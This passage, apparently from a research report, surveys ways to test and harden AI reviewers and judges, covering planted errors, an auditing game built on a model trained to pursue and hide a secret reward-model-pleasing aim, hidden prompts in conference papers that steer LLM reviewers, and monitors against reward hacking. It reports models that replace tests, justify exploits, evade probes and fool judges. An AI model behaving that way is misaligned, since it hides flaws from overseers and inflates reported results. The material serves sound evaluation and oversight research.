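The estimate can be wrong even if nothing has leaked. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of the seeds but only 40% of real errors, perhaps because the planted passages read slightly oddly. If there are 60 real errors, it finds 24 and misses 36, but the evaluator estimates that it missed only 16. If 30% of the seeds had also leaked, the estimate would fall to about nine. Seeds that are harder to find than real errors make the estimate too high, so a good reviewer looks poor.

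Two recent benchmarks show how much the choice of planted errors matters. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025, because peer-reviewed papers should contain fewer serious errors of their own. A language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed each paper's main claims and then altered the text to undermine one of them. A fresh copy of the same model removed edits that explicitly pointed out a mistake or only repeated a limitation already stated in the paper.

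Next, the model discarded the errors it judged too easy. It then searched for the rest, and the researchers dropped any it found. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. After some of these were lost for technical reasons, 713 paper-error pairs remained. Three people with graduate-level training in machine learning checked a sample of 58 errors, with two judging each one, and accepted 57.

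Xi and colleagues then told five models to look for errors and let each return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. A text-matching program and a judge checked whether any of the passages contained the planted error. Their results matched human judgments in 246 of 253 cases.

| Model | Found with its first guess | Within three guesses | Within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
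| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The last column partly reflects how many passages each model reports. GPT-5 usually returned nine and Gemini four, so GPT-5 had more chances to be right but also gave people more false leads to check. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

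Using 39.1% in the formula for missed errors would be a mistake. The filter had removed the errors that a model could find, so the remaining ones are probably harder to find than the average mistake in a real paper. *FLAWS* is better suited to comparing reviewers.

In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted many errors in each paper instead of one. They used 220 papers that three leading AI conferences had chosen for oral presentation. Several models each produced a corrupted version of a paper, with 10 to 20 errors of eight kinds, including faulty logic, overstated claims and fabricated references. After quality control, an average of more than ten valid errors per paper remained. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reported problem matched a planted one.

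In a single reading of the 46 papers from NeurIPS, GPT-5 did best, finding 51.4% of the planted errors on average. But it found 72.4% of those planted by GPT-5 and only 37.1% of those planted by GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. Suppose the same reviewer also found 36 real errors. An evaluator would estimate that it had missed 14 real errors if GPT-5 had planted the test errors, and 61 if GLM-4.6 had. In this case, the choice of which model plants the errors affects the estimate more than a 30% leak does.

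Part of the reason is that most models found the errors GPT-5 planted easier to detect. Tu and colleagues add that models often did better on errors they had planted themselves. Their detailed figures support this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found more of its own errors than of any other model's, but not for Grok 4, which found fewer of its own than of most other models'. An evaluator can avoid this possible bias by having one model plant the errors and a different one review.

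Detection also depends on the kind of error. In the most thorough setting, where several specialised agents examined each paper, GPT-5 found 80.6% of the errors it had planted in the ICML papers. It found 93.1% of the fabricated references but only 62.0% of the overstated claims. If the reviewer finds ten real overstated claims, it has missed about six more according to the rate for overstated claims, but only about two according to the overall rate. Evaluators should therefore apply the formula separately to each kind of error and add up the results.

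Some reviewers only give a score, and planted errors may lower it only slightly. An ordinary GPT-5 reviewer gave the original ICML papers an average of 7.27 out of 10 and the versions with errors planted by GPT-5 an average of 6.63. When Tu and colleagues gave the reviewer a list of detected problems before it scored the papers, the averages fell to 6.93 and 6.45. They describe these reviews as more discriminating, but the difference between sound and corrupted papers shrank from 0.64 to 0.48. With Gemini as the reviewer, it grew slightly, from 0.42 to 0.50. The lists made both reviewers stricter, but stricter scoring doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is better at telling good papers from bad ones.

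A reviewer can also learn what planted errors look like in general. Tu and colleagues trained small models on about 5,000 corrupted passages and tested them on passages from other papers. The share of errors found by one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 40.5% to 56.6%. When each model could report only one error, the trained Qwen3-8B found more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test papers were new, but models that planted the training errors also planted the test errors. Qwen3-8B may therefore have become better at finding mistakes, or just at recognizing the kinds those models write. A test on real errors would show which. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors can't fully represent natural ones, and that documented real errors are scarce.

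### Planting a hidden objective in a model

Evaluators can also test an audit of an AI system by planting a fault in the system itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and challenged four teams to find it.

The model's aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. The organisers wrote false documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not only the 47 rewarded behaviours. The organisers also trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

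The teams knew nothing about the aim or how the organisers had created it. Three of them had the training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was false. Two of these could also use sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the aim? | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
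| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Access to the training data seems to explain why three teams succeeded, since all three solved the case by finding the false documents. However, the fourth team also differed in being from outside Anthropic, and four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. Marks and colleagues point out that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the key information outright. A real model might acquire a bad aim from many small influences that no single document reveals.

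The planted material also left accidental clues that real faults would not leave. Team 3 first found the false documents by searching for an invented person's name that it had seen elsewhere in the training data. The model that wrote the documents tended to reuse a few names, so the search turned up a false document about a different person with the same name. Marks and colleagues doubt that this affected the outcome, because the team was about to search for the right keywords anyway. Labels that the organisers had meant to remove also helped Team 2, because they remained in 44 of about 70,000 training examples.

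The organisers had to contain a leak during the game. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, but a member in New York solved the case in 90 minutes. Most of the others were in California and had not woken up yet. The organisers put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in one team, and everyone else in another. Without the split, the remaining members would have learned the answer, and the game would have produced three results instead of four.

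### Why a published case cannot be used blind again

Marks and colleagues published the aim, the method and all 52 biases. This lets other researchers check and build on the work, but an auditor who has read the paper knows what to look for. An auditor can get the full list just by asking the model about the invented study that supposedly discovered the biases. Team 4 failed after more than 70 hours because it did not know to ask this.

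The researchers met the same problem in their own follow-up. The people who tested eight auditing techniques already knew the answer, so it was hard to tell how useful each technique would have been to someone who didn't. For example, searching the training data for phrases such as "AI model" worked, but the researchers could only guess whether a blind auditor would have thought of it.

An AI auditor may have learned about the case in training, or it may look up the paper, as agents did with the Cybench puzzles. But puzzles with exact answers are easier to look up than a model's aims.

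To measure this, an evaluator could compare the auditor's success on the published case with its success on a new one built by the same method. The evaluator could also question the auditor about published cases beforehand, as OpenAI did when it tested whether models remembered SWE-bench tasks. If the auditor describes the planted aim, the case is no longer a blind test. Even an auditor that doesn't describe it may recognise the case once it sees the model's odd behaviour. Published cases remain useful for practice, like the hacking competitions to which Marks and colleagues compare their game.

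### Hidden prompts in conference papers

Conferences have begun to plant items to catch human reviewers who secretly use AI. ICML did so in 2026, when some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added text to each paper that people would not normally see but a language model would. The text instructed the model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

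The organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. The detection method, from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), is designed to limit the chance of accusing even one innocent reviewer across a whole conference, without assuming anything about how people write. ICML put that chance at 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

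The trap missed many violations. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, the 795 reviews caught imply a total of about 1,000, but this estimate covers only reviewers who uploaded the paper and pasted in the model's answer. Reviewers who rewrote the answer could escape detection. Dudík reports that a survey and AI-detection software run on some of the reviews both suggest substantially higher rates of rule-breaking. As with *FLAWS*, the hidden text measures how often reviewers fail one particular kind of test.

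NeurIPS, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, planted hidden prompts in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how reviewers found them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw some of the prompts because he sometimes converts papers to Word documents when reviewing. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. Others discussed the prompts on Reddit and other social media. The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the details without making the prompts less effective, but the article could already quote some of the phrases.

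The prompts also cast suspicion on authors. When Auer found a prompt in the first paper he reviewed, he assumed its authors had inserted it. He rejected the paper, then withdrew the flag after finding a prompt in a second paper and seeing the discussion online. This is the only case The Transmitter documents. Auer thinks other papers may have suffered in the same way, but nobody has counted them. The organisers told reviewers who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but this would not have helped authors whose reviewers blamed them for the prompt without reporting it.

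NeurIPS could have told all its reviewers in advance that the organisers might add hidden text, and that they should report it without lowering the score. This would also have warned rule-breakers, but ICML's experience suggests that the drawback is tolerable. ICML's method was public for almost the entire review period and still caught 506 reviewers. Those were probably the careless ones, and later rule-breakers may be more careful. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post critical of the ICML operation, predicts that people will check papers for hidden text before giving them to a chatbot.

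The phrases quoted from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper", are weak evidence of AI use because a person might write them. If organisers use the same phrase in many papers, anybody who learns it can delete it from all their reviews. Choosing a random pair of phrases for each paper avoids both problems, because knowing one pair doesn't help anyone guess the others. Reviewers who know the method can still remove any hidden text they find.

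### Exposure limits in computerised exams

Exam boards faced the same problem decades earlier. In a computerised adaptive test, a program chooses each question from a pool based on the candidate's answers so far. It tends to pick the questions that reveal most about a candidate's ability, so a large share of candidates see the same small part of the pool. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, and memorise questions. They reconstructed enough of the pool that the Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, temporarily cut back the computerised sessions.

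One widely used defence is the Sympson–Hetter method, which researchers at a US Navy laboratory had developed in the 1980s. It sets a limit on the share of candidates who see any one question. The test developer

1. chooses the limit, for example 20% of candidates;
2. gives every question a show rate of 1, meaning that the program always shows the question when it selects it;
3. simulates the test on thousands of artificial candidates and records how often the program selects each question;
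4. lowers the show rate of any question selected too often to the limit divided by its selection rate, and sets the others to 1;
5. repeats the simulation with the new rates, because holding back one question makes the program select others more often, and continues until no question exceeds the limit.

In the real exam, the program draws a random number each time it selects a question. If the number is above the question's show rate, the program sets the question aside for that candidate and selects the next best one. For example, a question that the program selects for 80% of candidates gets a show rate of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 in the first round.

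The limit on the share of candidates who see any one question can't be lower than the length of the test divided by the size of the pool. If each candidate answers 30 questions from a pool of 300, an average of 10% of candidates will see each question. A strict limit makes the test less precise, because the program more often has to use its second or third choice of question.

The method also offers little protection against people who share the questions they remember. If each candidate has a 20% chance of seeing a question, a group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one member who sees it, and a group of 20 has a 99% chance. The limit makes it harder for one person to learn the pool, but the number of people who have seen a question keeps growing while it is in use.

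Seeded audits can overuse their best items in the same way, because an evaluator will want to reuse the seeds that best separate good reviewers from poor ones. A limit on how often each seed is used would spread use across the pool. Drawing seeds at random, as in Truong and colleagues' random testing, spreads use evenly but ignores how informative each seed is.

### Crowdworkers who pool what they know

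Crowdsourcing platforms pay people to do many small tasks, such as labelling images. Clients usually run a seeded audit of these human reviewers by mixing in a few questions whose answers they already know, and use the results to judge the quality of a worker's other answers.

Check questions are expensive to prepare, so clients have few of them and reuse them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who share information can infer which questions are likely to be checks. They built a browser add-on that pooled this information on a server and marked the suspected questions, and tested it on data from a real platform. An earlier paper, Checco's *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice.

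The add-on marked the test questions without giving workers the answers, but that can be enough to distort the measurement. Workers who used it spent more time on the marked questions. If the extra time makes them more accurate there, the client will overestimate their accuracy on the other questions.

Checco and colleagues found that workers took more care over the questions marked as checks without neglecting the others, so overall quality rose. But workers trying to earn as much as possible per hour would have a reason to rush the unmarked questions. Clients could not detect this with their usual checks, because these workers would still answer the check questions carefully.

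### Rotating, retiring and comparing seeds

An evaluator can measure a leak by including fresh seeds, which no reviewer has seen, in every audit alongside the old ones. If both sets are equally hard, the leaked share of the old set is

ℓ = (rate on old seeds − rate on fresh seeds) ÷ (1 − rate on fresh seeds).

With rates of 0.72 and 0.60, this gives 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.3, the leak in the first example. The evaluator should then estimate missed errors from the fresh seeds alone.

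With 50 old and 50 fresh seeds, an evaluator would detect this leak only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 240 of each. A small audit that finds no difference between the two is therefore poor evidence that nothing has leaked.

The two sets must also be equally hard, which is difficult to ensure if they are made at different times. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, changing the model that planted the errors shifted GPT-5's detection rate by up to 35 points, far more than the 12 points that this leak adds. The evaluator should make one large batch, choose at random which seeds to use first, and keep the rest in reserve. The used and unused seeds will then differ only by chance and exposure. Even unused seeds eventually become less reliable, because papers that are new today will be in the training data of later models. A model that remembers a paper's original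 text may spot the altered passage without understanding the error, which is why *FLAWS* uses recent papers.

How long a seed can stay in use depends on how fast seeds leak and how much error the evaluator will accept. To keep the estimate of missed errors within 10% of the truth, the leaked share must stay below about 6% if the reviewer's true detection rate is 0.6, and below about 2% if it is 0.2. Suppose each session leaks 2% of the seeds that were still secret. Then 5.9% of a batch has leaked after three sessions and 7.8% after four, so the evaluator can use the batch four times with the stronger reviewer before retiring it. With the weaker reviewer, the second use is close to the limit because 2% of the batch has leaked by then.

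Rotating seeds slows this down but doesn't remove the need for new ones. An evaluator with 400 seeds who uses 100 per session can go four sessions without repeating one. If each seed is good for four uses, the evaluator still needs an average of 25 new seeds per session. Making them takes work, since only 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote for *FLAWS* ended up in usable papers.

This schedule assumes a slow, steady leak. When somebody publishes part of a batch, as happened with the NeurIPS prompts, the evaluator should retire the whole batch at once, because others may have copied the rest. *FLAWS* is public, so an evaluator who needs a blind test should use its method to make new seeds instead of using the published ones.

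Replacing individual seeds won't help if reviewers have learned to recognise how the evaluator makes them. The evaluator needs to vary the method too, by using several models to plant errors and adding some that people wrote or that authors have admitted in real papers. If a reviewer's detection rate drops sharply on seeds made by a new method, either the new seeds are harder or the reviewer had learned the old style. If a second reviewer that has had no contact with earlier seeds shows the same drop, the new seeds are probably harder.

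Finally, the evaluator has to record every planted error and remove it after the audit. Otherwise, a bug that the reviewer misses could end up in a working product. Planting errors in copies is safer, because a missed error then harms nobody and no author is held responsible for someone else's fault.

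## Making a judge harder to exploit

A seeded audit can show an operator that a judge accepts bad work, but it doesn't improve the judge. Telling the judge to be more careful may not help much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou instructed a judge to work out each answer for itself and reject the submission if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that the policy wrote after self-play.

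### Making the judge answer first

The same judge could solve about 93% of these problems alone, but when it was shown a submission, it tended to agree with it. Zhou therefore made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted the submission only if the two answers matched. Gozel, whose reply is discussed below, calls this commit-first judging. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012 on the same 128 questions, although the judge could still see the submission.

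The reason it works takes two steps. If the submission is wrong, the judge accepts it only when its own answer is identical, so its own answer must be wrong too. Wrong acceptances therefore can't be more common than the judge's own mistakes:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy,

where the accuracy is for the questions that the policy got wrong. An accuracy of 0.93 gives a limit of 0.07. The measured rate was lower still because a judge that makes a mistake usually makes a different one from the policy.

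The limit holds only if seeing the submission doesn't make the judge's own answer worse. Hiding the submission until the judge has answered removes that risk. When Zhou did this on the full set of 1,319 questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after self-play. Zhou also used this version as the training reward in three runs, and the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audits. The method kept the score from being inflated, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

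However, the limit is an average over many questions. On a question that the judge gets wrong, it will accept its own mistake and reject the correct answer. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested what happens when a system optimises its answer to one such question. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, with each round building on the two best programs so far. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as overrated if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a second set of tests not used for selection.

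| Task | Overrated programs with an ordinary judge (two runs) | Overrated programs with commit-first judging (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging solved the problem because the judge's own program was correct. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, and the selected programs came to share that fault. One run mostly recovered. The other ended with programs that scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own program, while the reported score was 0.99.

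An operator can check for this beforehand by having the judge solve the task a few times and testing its solutions, which cost Gozel 15 pence or less per judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and, as an ordinary judge, overrated only four of 96 programs. The more expensive Opus solved it in one of three attempts. Gozel concludes that the check predicts where commit-first judging is safe. But with one correct solution in three, Opus could easily have committed to a wrong program, so its success on that task may have been partly luck. Three attempts are too few to tell.

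The experiment covered four small tasks, and two of them offered nothing to exploit because Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the main finding fits Zhou's results. When judges picked the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with eight billion parameters, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion, which got most of the problems wrong.

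Few operators seem to use the method. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none made the judge commit first. Nine had it reason step by step with the submission already in view. A similar instruction left the false-positive rate in Zhou's study at 0.719.

Commit-first judging doesn't carry over to essays or scientific papers because two good essays on the same question will not match. Somebody would have to decide whether the submitted essay is as good as the judge's own, and a persuasive writer can exploit that kind of judgement. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a marking scheme instead, but has not tested this. A judge of papers could also commit to the parts that have one right answer, such as a recalculated average. This would catch arithmetic errors but not a badly designed experiment.

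### Panels of judges

Asking several judges should help if they make different mistakes. If three judges each independently accept half of all wrong answers, all three will accept only one in eight. Zhou tried this with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and passed an answer only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 43.8% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 55.2% afterwards. The average across the three runs was 65% after self-play.

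If the three judges had made mistakes independently, they would have jointly accepted about 24% of wrong answers before self-play, which is the product of their separate false-positive rates. The panel therefore did badly at first mainly because its members made the same mistakes. After self-play, each judge was so easily fooled that even independent judges would have jointly accepted about 47% of wrong answers.

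Zhou proves that a different voting rule would not have solved the problem. The proof assumes that every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible. It covers any rule under which an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection, including majority and unanimous votes. Under any such rule, the panel is also more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, so a policy that learns to make its mistakes look more plausible will get more of them accepted. A panel can avoid this only if some member responds to something other than plausibility, for example by running the code.

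Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses panels of judges whose scores are averaged. The variance of the panel's error follows the formula given earlier for correlated test runs, with judges in place of runs. As the panel grows, the variance falls towards a floor of ρσ², where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation is 0.5. Five judges reduce the panel's standard deviation to 7.7, and adding more can't bring it below 7.1.

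Selection then exploits the error that remains. If an operator keeps the best of K drafts, and the errors have no unusually heavy tails, the winner's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

√(2 × variance of the panel's error × ln K).

With 100 drafts, the limit is 30 points for one judge and 24 for the panel of five. With 1,000 drafts, the panel's limit rises to 29, so having ten times as many drafts cancels nearly all the benefit of the four extra judges.

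The judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives five extra points to papers with confident abstracts. The scores will look exactly as they would if those papers really were five points better. Disagreement reveals only the errors judges don't share, so a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring the shared error requires evidence from outside the panel.

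Their own test shows that panels can still be useful. For each of a set of school maths problems, judges picked the best of 32 answers written by a very weak model. More than a third of the problems had at least one correct answer to pick. The five-judge panel picked a correct answer for 10% of all the problems, about three percentage points more than single judges did on average. The panel also overstated the quality of its choices less than single judges did. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly picked better answers than a plain average.

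Panels also look weaker when compared with their best member rather than an average one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of short texts were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. On one dataset the panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points, and on the other two it lost by 6.5 and 2.5. When all nine agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

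*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether the newest models from competing companies make a better panel, using 400 pairs of responses, each with one response known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
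| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest models made few mistakes, but they tended to make the same ones, even though they came from different companies. Adding the weak models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, but the panel of eleven was slightly less accurate than the panel of three. On a second dataset, where the strong models were only about 70% accurate, the mixed panel did best. A mixed panel therefore seems most useful where no single judge is very good.

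*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit on the accuracy of any system that chooses among its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to one model. Accuracy can't exceed one minus the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Across 67 models, that share was 5.2% on open-ended mathematics, more than twice what a statistical model fitted to their errors predicted. To learn how much a panel adds, an operator therefore has to count how often all its members fail together, which requires some questions with known answers.

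### Tests, reference answers and human marking

Once the tests exist, running code takes fewer resources than the other checks, but it misses faults that the tests don't trigger. In Gozel's interval task, every overrated program passed all the tests used in the selection because no test contained an input on which the correct and faulty programs gave different results. The hidden tests used random inputs and caught the fault. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends extra tests that the agent doesn't know about, which can expose a program that only handles the values in the visible tests. It also recommends protecting the test files. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited these files, but the edits had no effect because the scorer restores the originals before it runs.

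Good tests take skill to write, and they need to be tested themselves. Gozel wrote 16 deliberately faulty programs to try out the hidden tests, which caught 15 of them. Two of the hidden checks also enforced requirements that were not in the task description.

A reference answer is easy to apply, but somebody has to produce one for every question. Thirteen of the 24 configurations in Gozel's survey show the judge a reference answer but let the judge decide, so a persuasive submission may still sway the result. An exact-match scorer can't be persuaded but can be too literal. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found a task about the colour of a line in a graph that accepted "blue" and rejected "light blue".

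People can mark almost any kind of work, including essays, but only a little of it, so a random sample makes the best use of their time. Suppose a judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 reports, and experts re-mark a random 180 of the accepted ones and find 30 bad. Then about 17% of the accepted reports are bad, with a 95% interval of 11% to 22%. A sample of 180 would be nearly as precise for a million reports. At 20 minutes per report, marking the sample would take 60 hours.

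The judge's own verdicts can reduce the amount of labelling, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. The sample also has to come from the model's current work, since training against the judge changes the judge's error rate. Human marks contain errors too, and Zhou cites research in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people marking them.

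### Penalising exploitation during training

The defences so far try to give bad work a lower score. An operator can instead monitor for exploitation and take reward away when the monitor detects it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three kinds of task with a known flaw in the reward. In programming, the model could replace the tests. In medical chat, it got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In writing biographies, it could gain more reward by adding details than it lost by making them up. The model discovered all three exploits without being prompted to. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

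They tried two kinds of monitor: a judge with 235 billion parameters that read the model's answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier, that read the model's internal activity.

On the programming tasks, the model still learned to exploit the tests in most runs when a simple penalty was used with either monitor. With the judge, it learned to justify its exploits, and 29% of them came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when there was no monitor. With the probe, it first used exploits that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe gave lower readings.

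A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Artificial monitors that were right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Real monitors' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn, unlike random mistakes. Four judges with similar accuracy before training also gave different results. The more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training and left the model better at programming.

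Small or rare penalties did not stop the exploitation. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but as the penalty came to dominate the reward, avoiding detection raised the model's reward more than solving the problem did. In the harshest setting, with a double penalty that rose with the probe's suspicion, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. When flagged attempts were left out of training instead of penalised, the model no longer shifted its internal activity, but it still found exploits that the probe missed.

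Easier problems reduced exploitation even without a monitor, from 100% of runs on the hard problems to 60% on the easy ones. This fits the earlier finding that a fake answer gains most when real ones are scarce.

Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive monitor, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or the gentler way of using the probe. In medical chat, this brought the model's agreement with wrong guesses down to the level of a model trained without the flaw, with little or no loss in performance. In the biographies, the improved judge cut exploitation by 86 percentage points and the improved probe by only nine. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and the researchers had chosen the flaws in advance, which made their job easier than that of an operator who doesn't know what the exploit will look like.

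### Why some checks should stay out of training

Once a monitor affects the reward, it becomes another judge that the model is trained to satisfy. If the monitor then raises fewer alarms, the model may be exploiting the flaw less often, or it may be evading the monitor better. Only a check that was not used in training can show which is happening.

A second judge is a weak choice for that check. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Zhou's fourth judge, outside the panel, failed in a similar way. The reserved check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as hidden tests, exact answers or blind human marking.

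An operator who keeps a check out of the reward but uses it to choose which trained model to release is still selecting for high scores on that check. The operator should therefore report the chosen model's score on a separate set of hidden questions.

### AI review of transcripts

Evaluators also use judges to search agents' transcripts for signs of cheating, because there are too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript. They receive a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the task's score and intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10, and the published figures count cases where the ratings average at least 5.

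CAISI first had its reviewers err on the side of flagging, for instance by flagging every web search, because people can discard a false alarm but never see a case the reviewer missed. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. Besides affecting the agents, clearer task rules reduced false alarms.

AISI estimated how much its monitor misses by testing it on known cases of cheating. This can't reveal kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised. Staff also read transcripts by hand for all of the institute's published capability results. AISI warns that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

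Mohl and colleagues measured the misses more directly. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four kinds of flaw in benchmark runs, including improper access to the answer by the agent, and compared the results with human grades. The table applies their rates for improper access to 1,000 transcripts, assuming that 100 contain a real case.

| Reviewer | Real cases found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
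|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 45 |
| Average of the two grades | 39 | 36 |
| A flag from either | 75 | 180 |

Even the most sensitive option misses a quarter of the cases, and people would have to check 255 transcripts to confirm the 75 it finds. The real miss rate may be higher, because the human graders could see the AI reviewers' output while grading the test transcripts and may have overlooked some of the same cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends that graders not see the AI reviewers' output.

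The guide also recommends checking a sample of the transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, since that is where its misses are. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 transcripts, and people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones. They find ten real cases in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. Scaled up to all 1,000 transcripts, that gives an estimated 80 cases caught and 32 missed, a catch rate of about 71%. With two cases in the unflagged sample, the estimate would drop to 56%. Measuring the catch rate well takes a lot of reading because real cases are rare. Mohl and colleagues aim for about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a case.

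Showing that cheating is rare takes less work. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − cheating rate × share of cases the reader notices)ⁿ.

If 5% of transcripts contain cheating and a careful person detects 80% of those cases, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is just under 5%. An AI reviewer that detects half of the cases would have to check about 120 transcripts to bring the chance that low. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the reviewing model changes, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

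Some cheating leaves no evidence in the transcript. In one case, an agent used a secret key that it seemed to remember from training, and neither the AI reviewers nor the human grader could decide whether that was a violation. They might not have noticed if the agent had not commented on the key. CAISI suggests that where rule-breaking is common, evaluators could add a judge to the scoring system to automatically fail transcripts with violations. This is reasonable for a test, but a developer who trains on the test will also be training against the judge.

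### What each defence assumes and costs

| Defence | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-first judging | The task has one right answer and the judge can find it | One extra solution per question, which the judge can reuse for every submission |
| Panel | The judges fail on different work | A full review by every member |
| Tests, reference answers and human marking | The tests cover what matters, or people can recognise good work | Expert time for each task or each sampled item |
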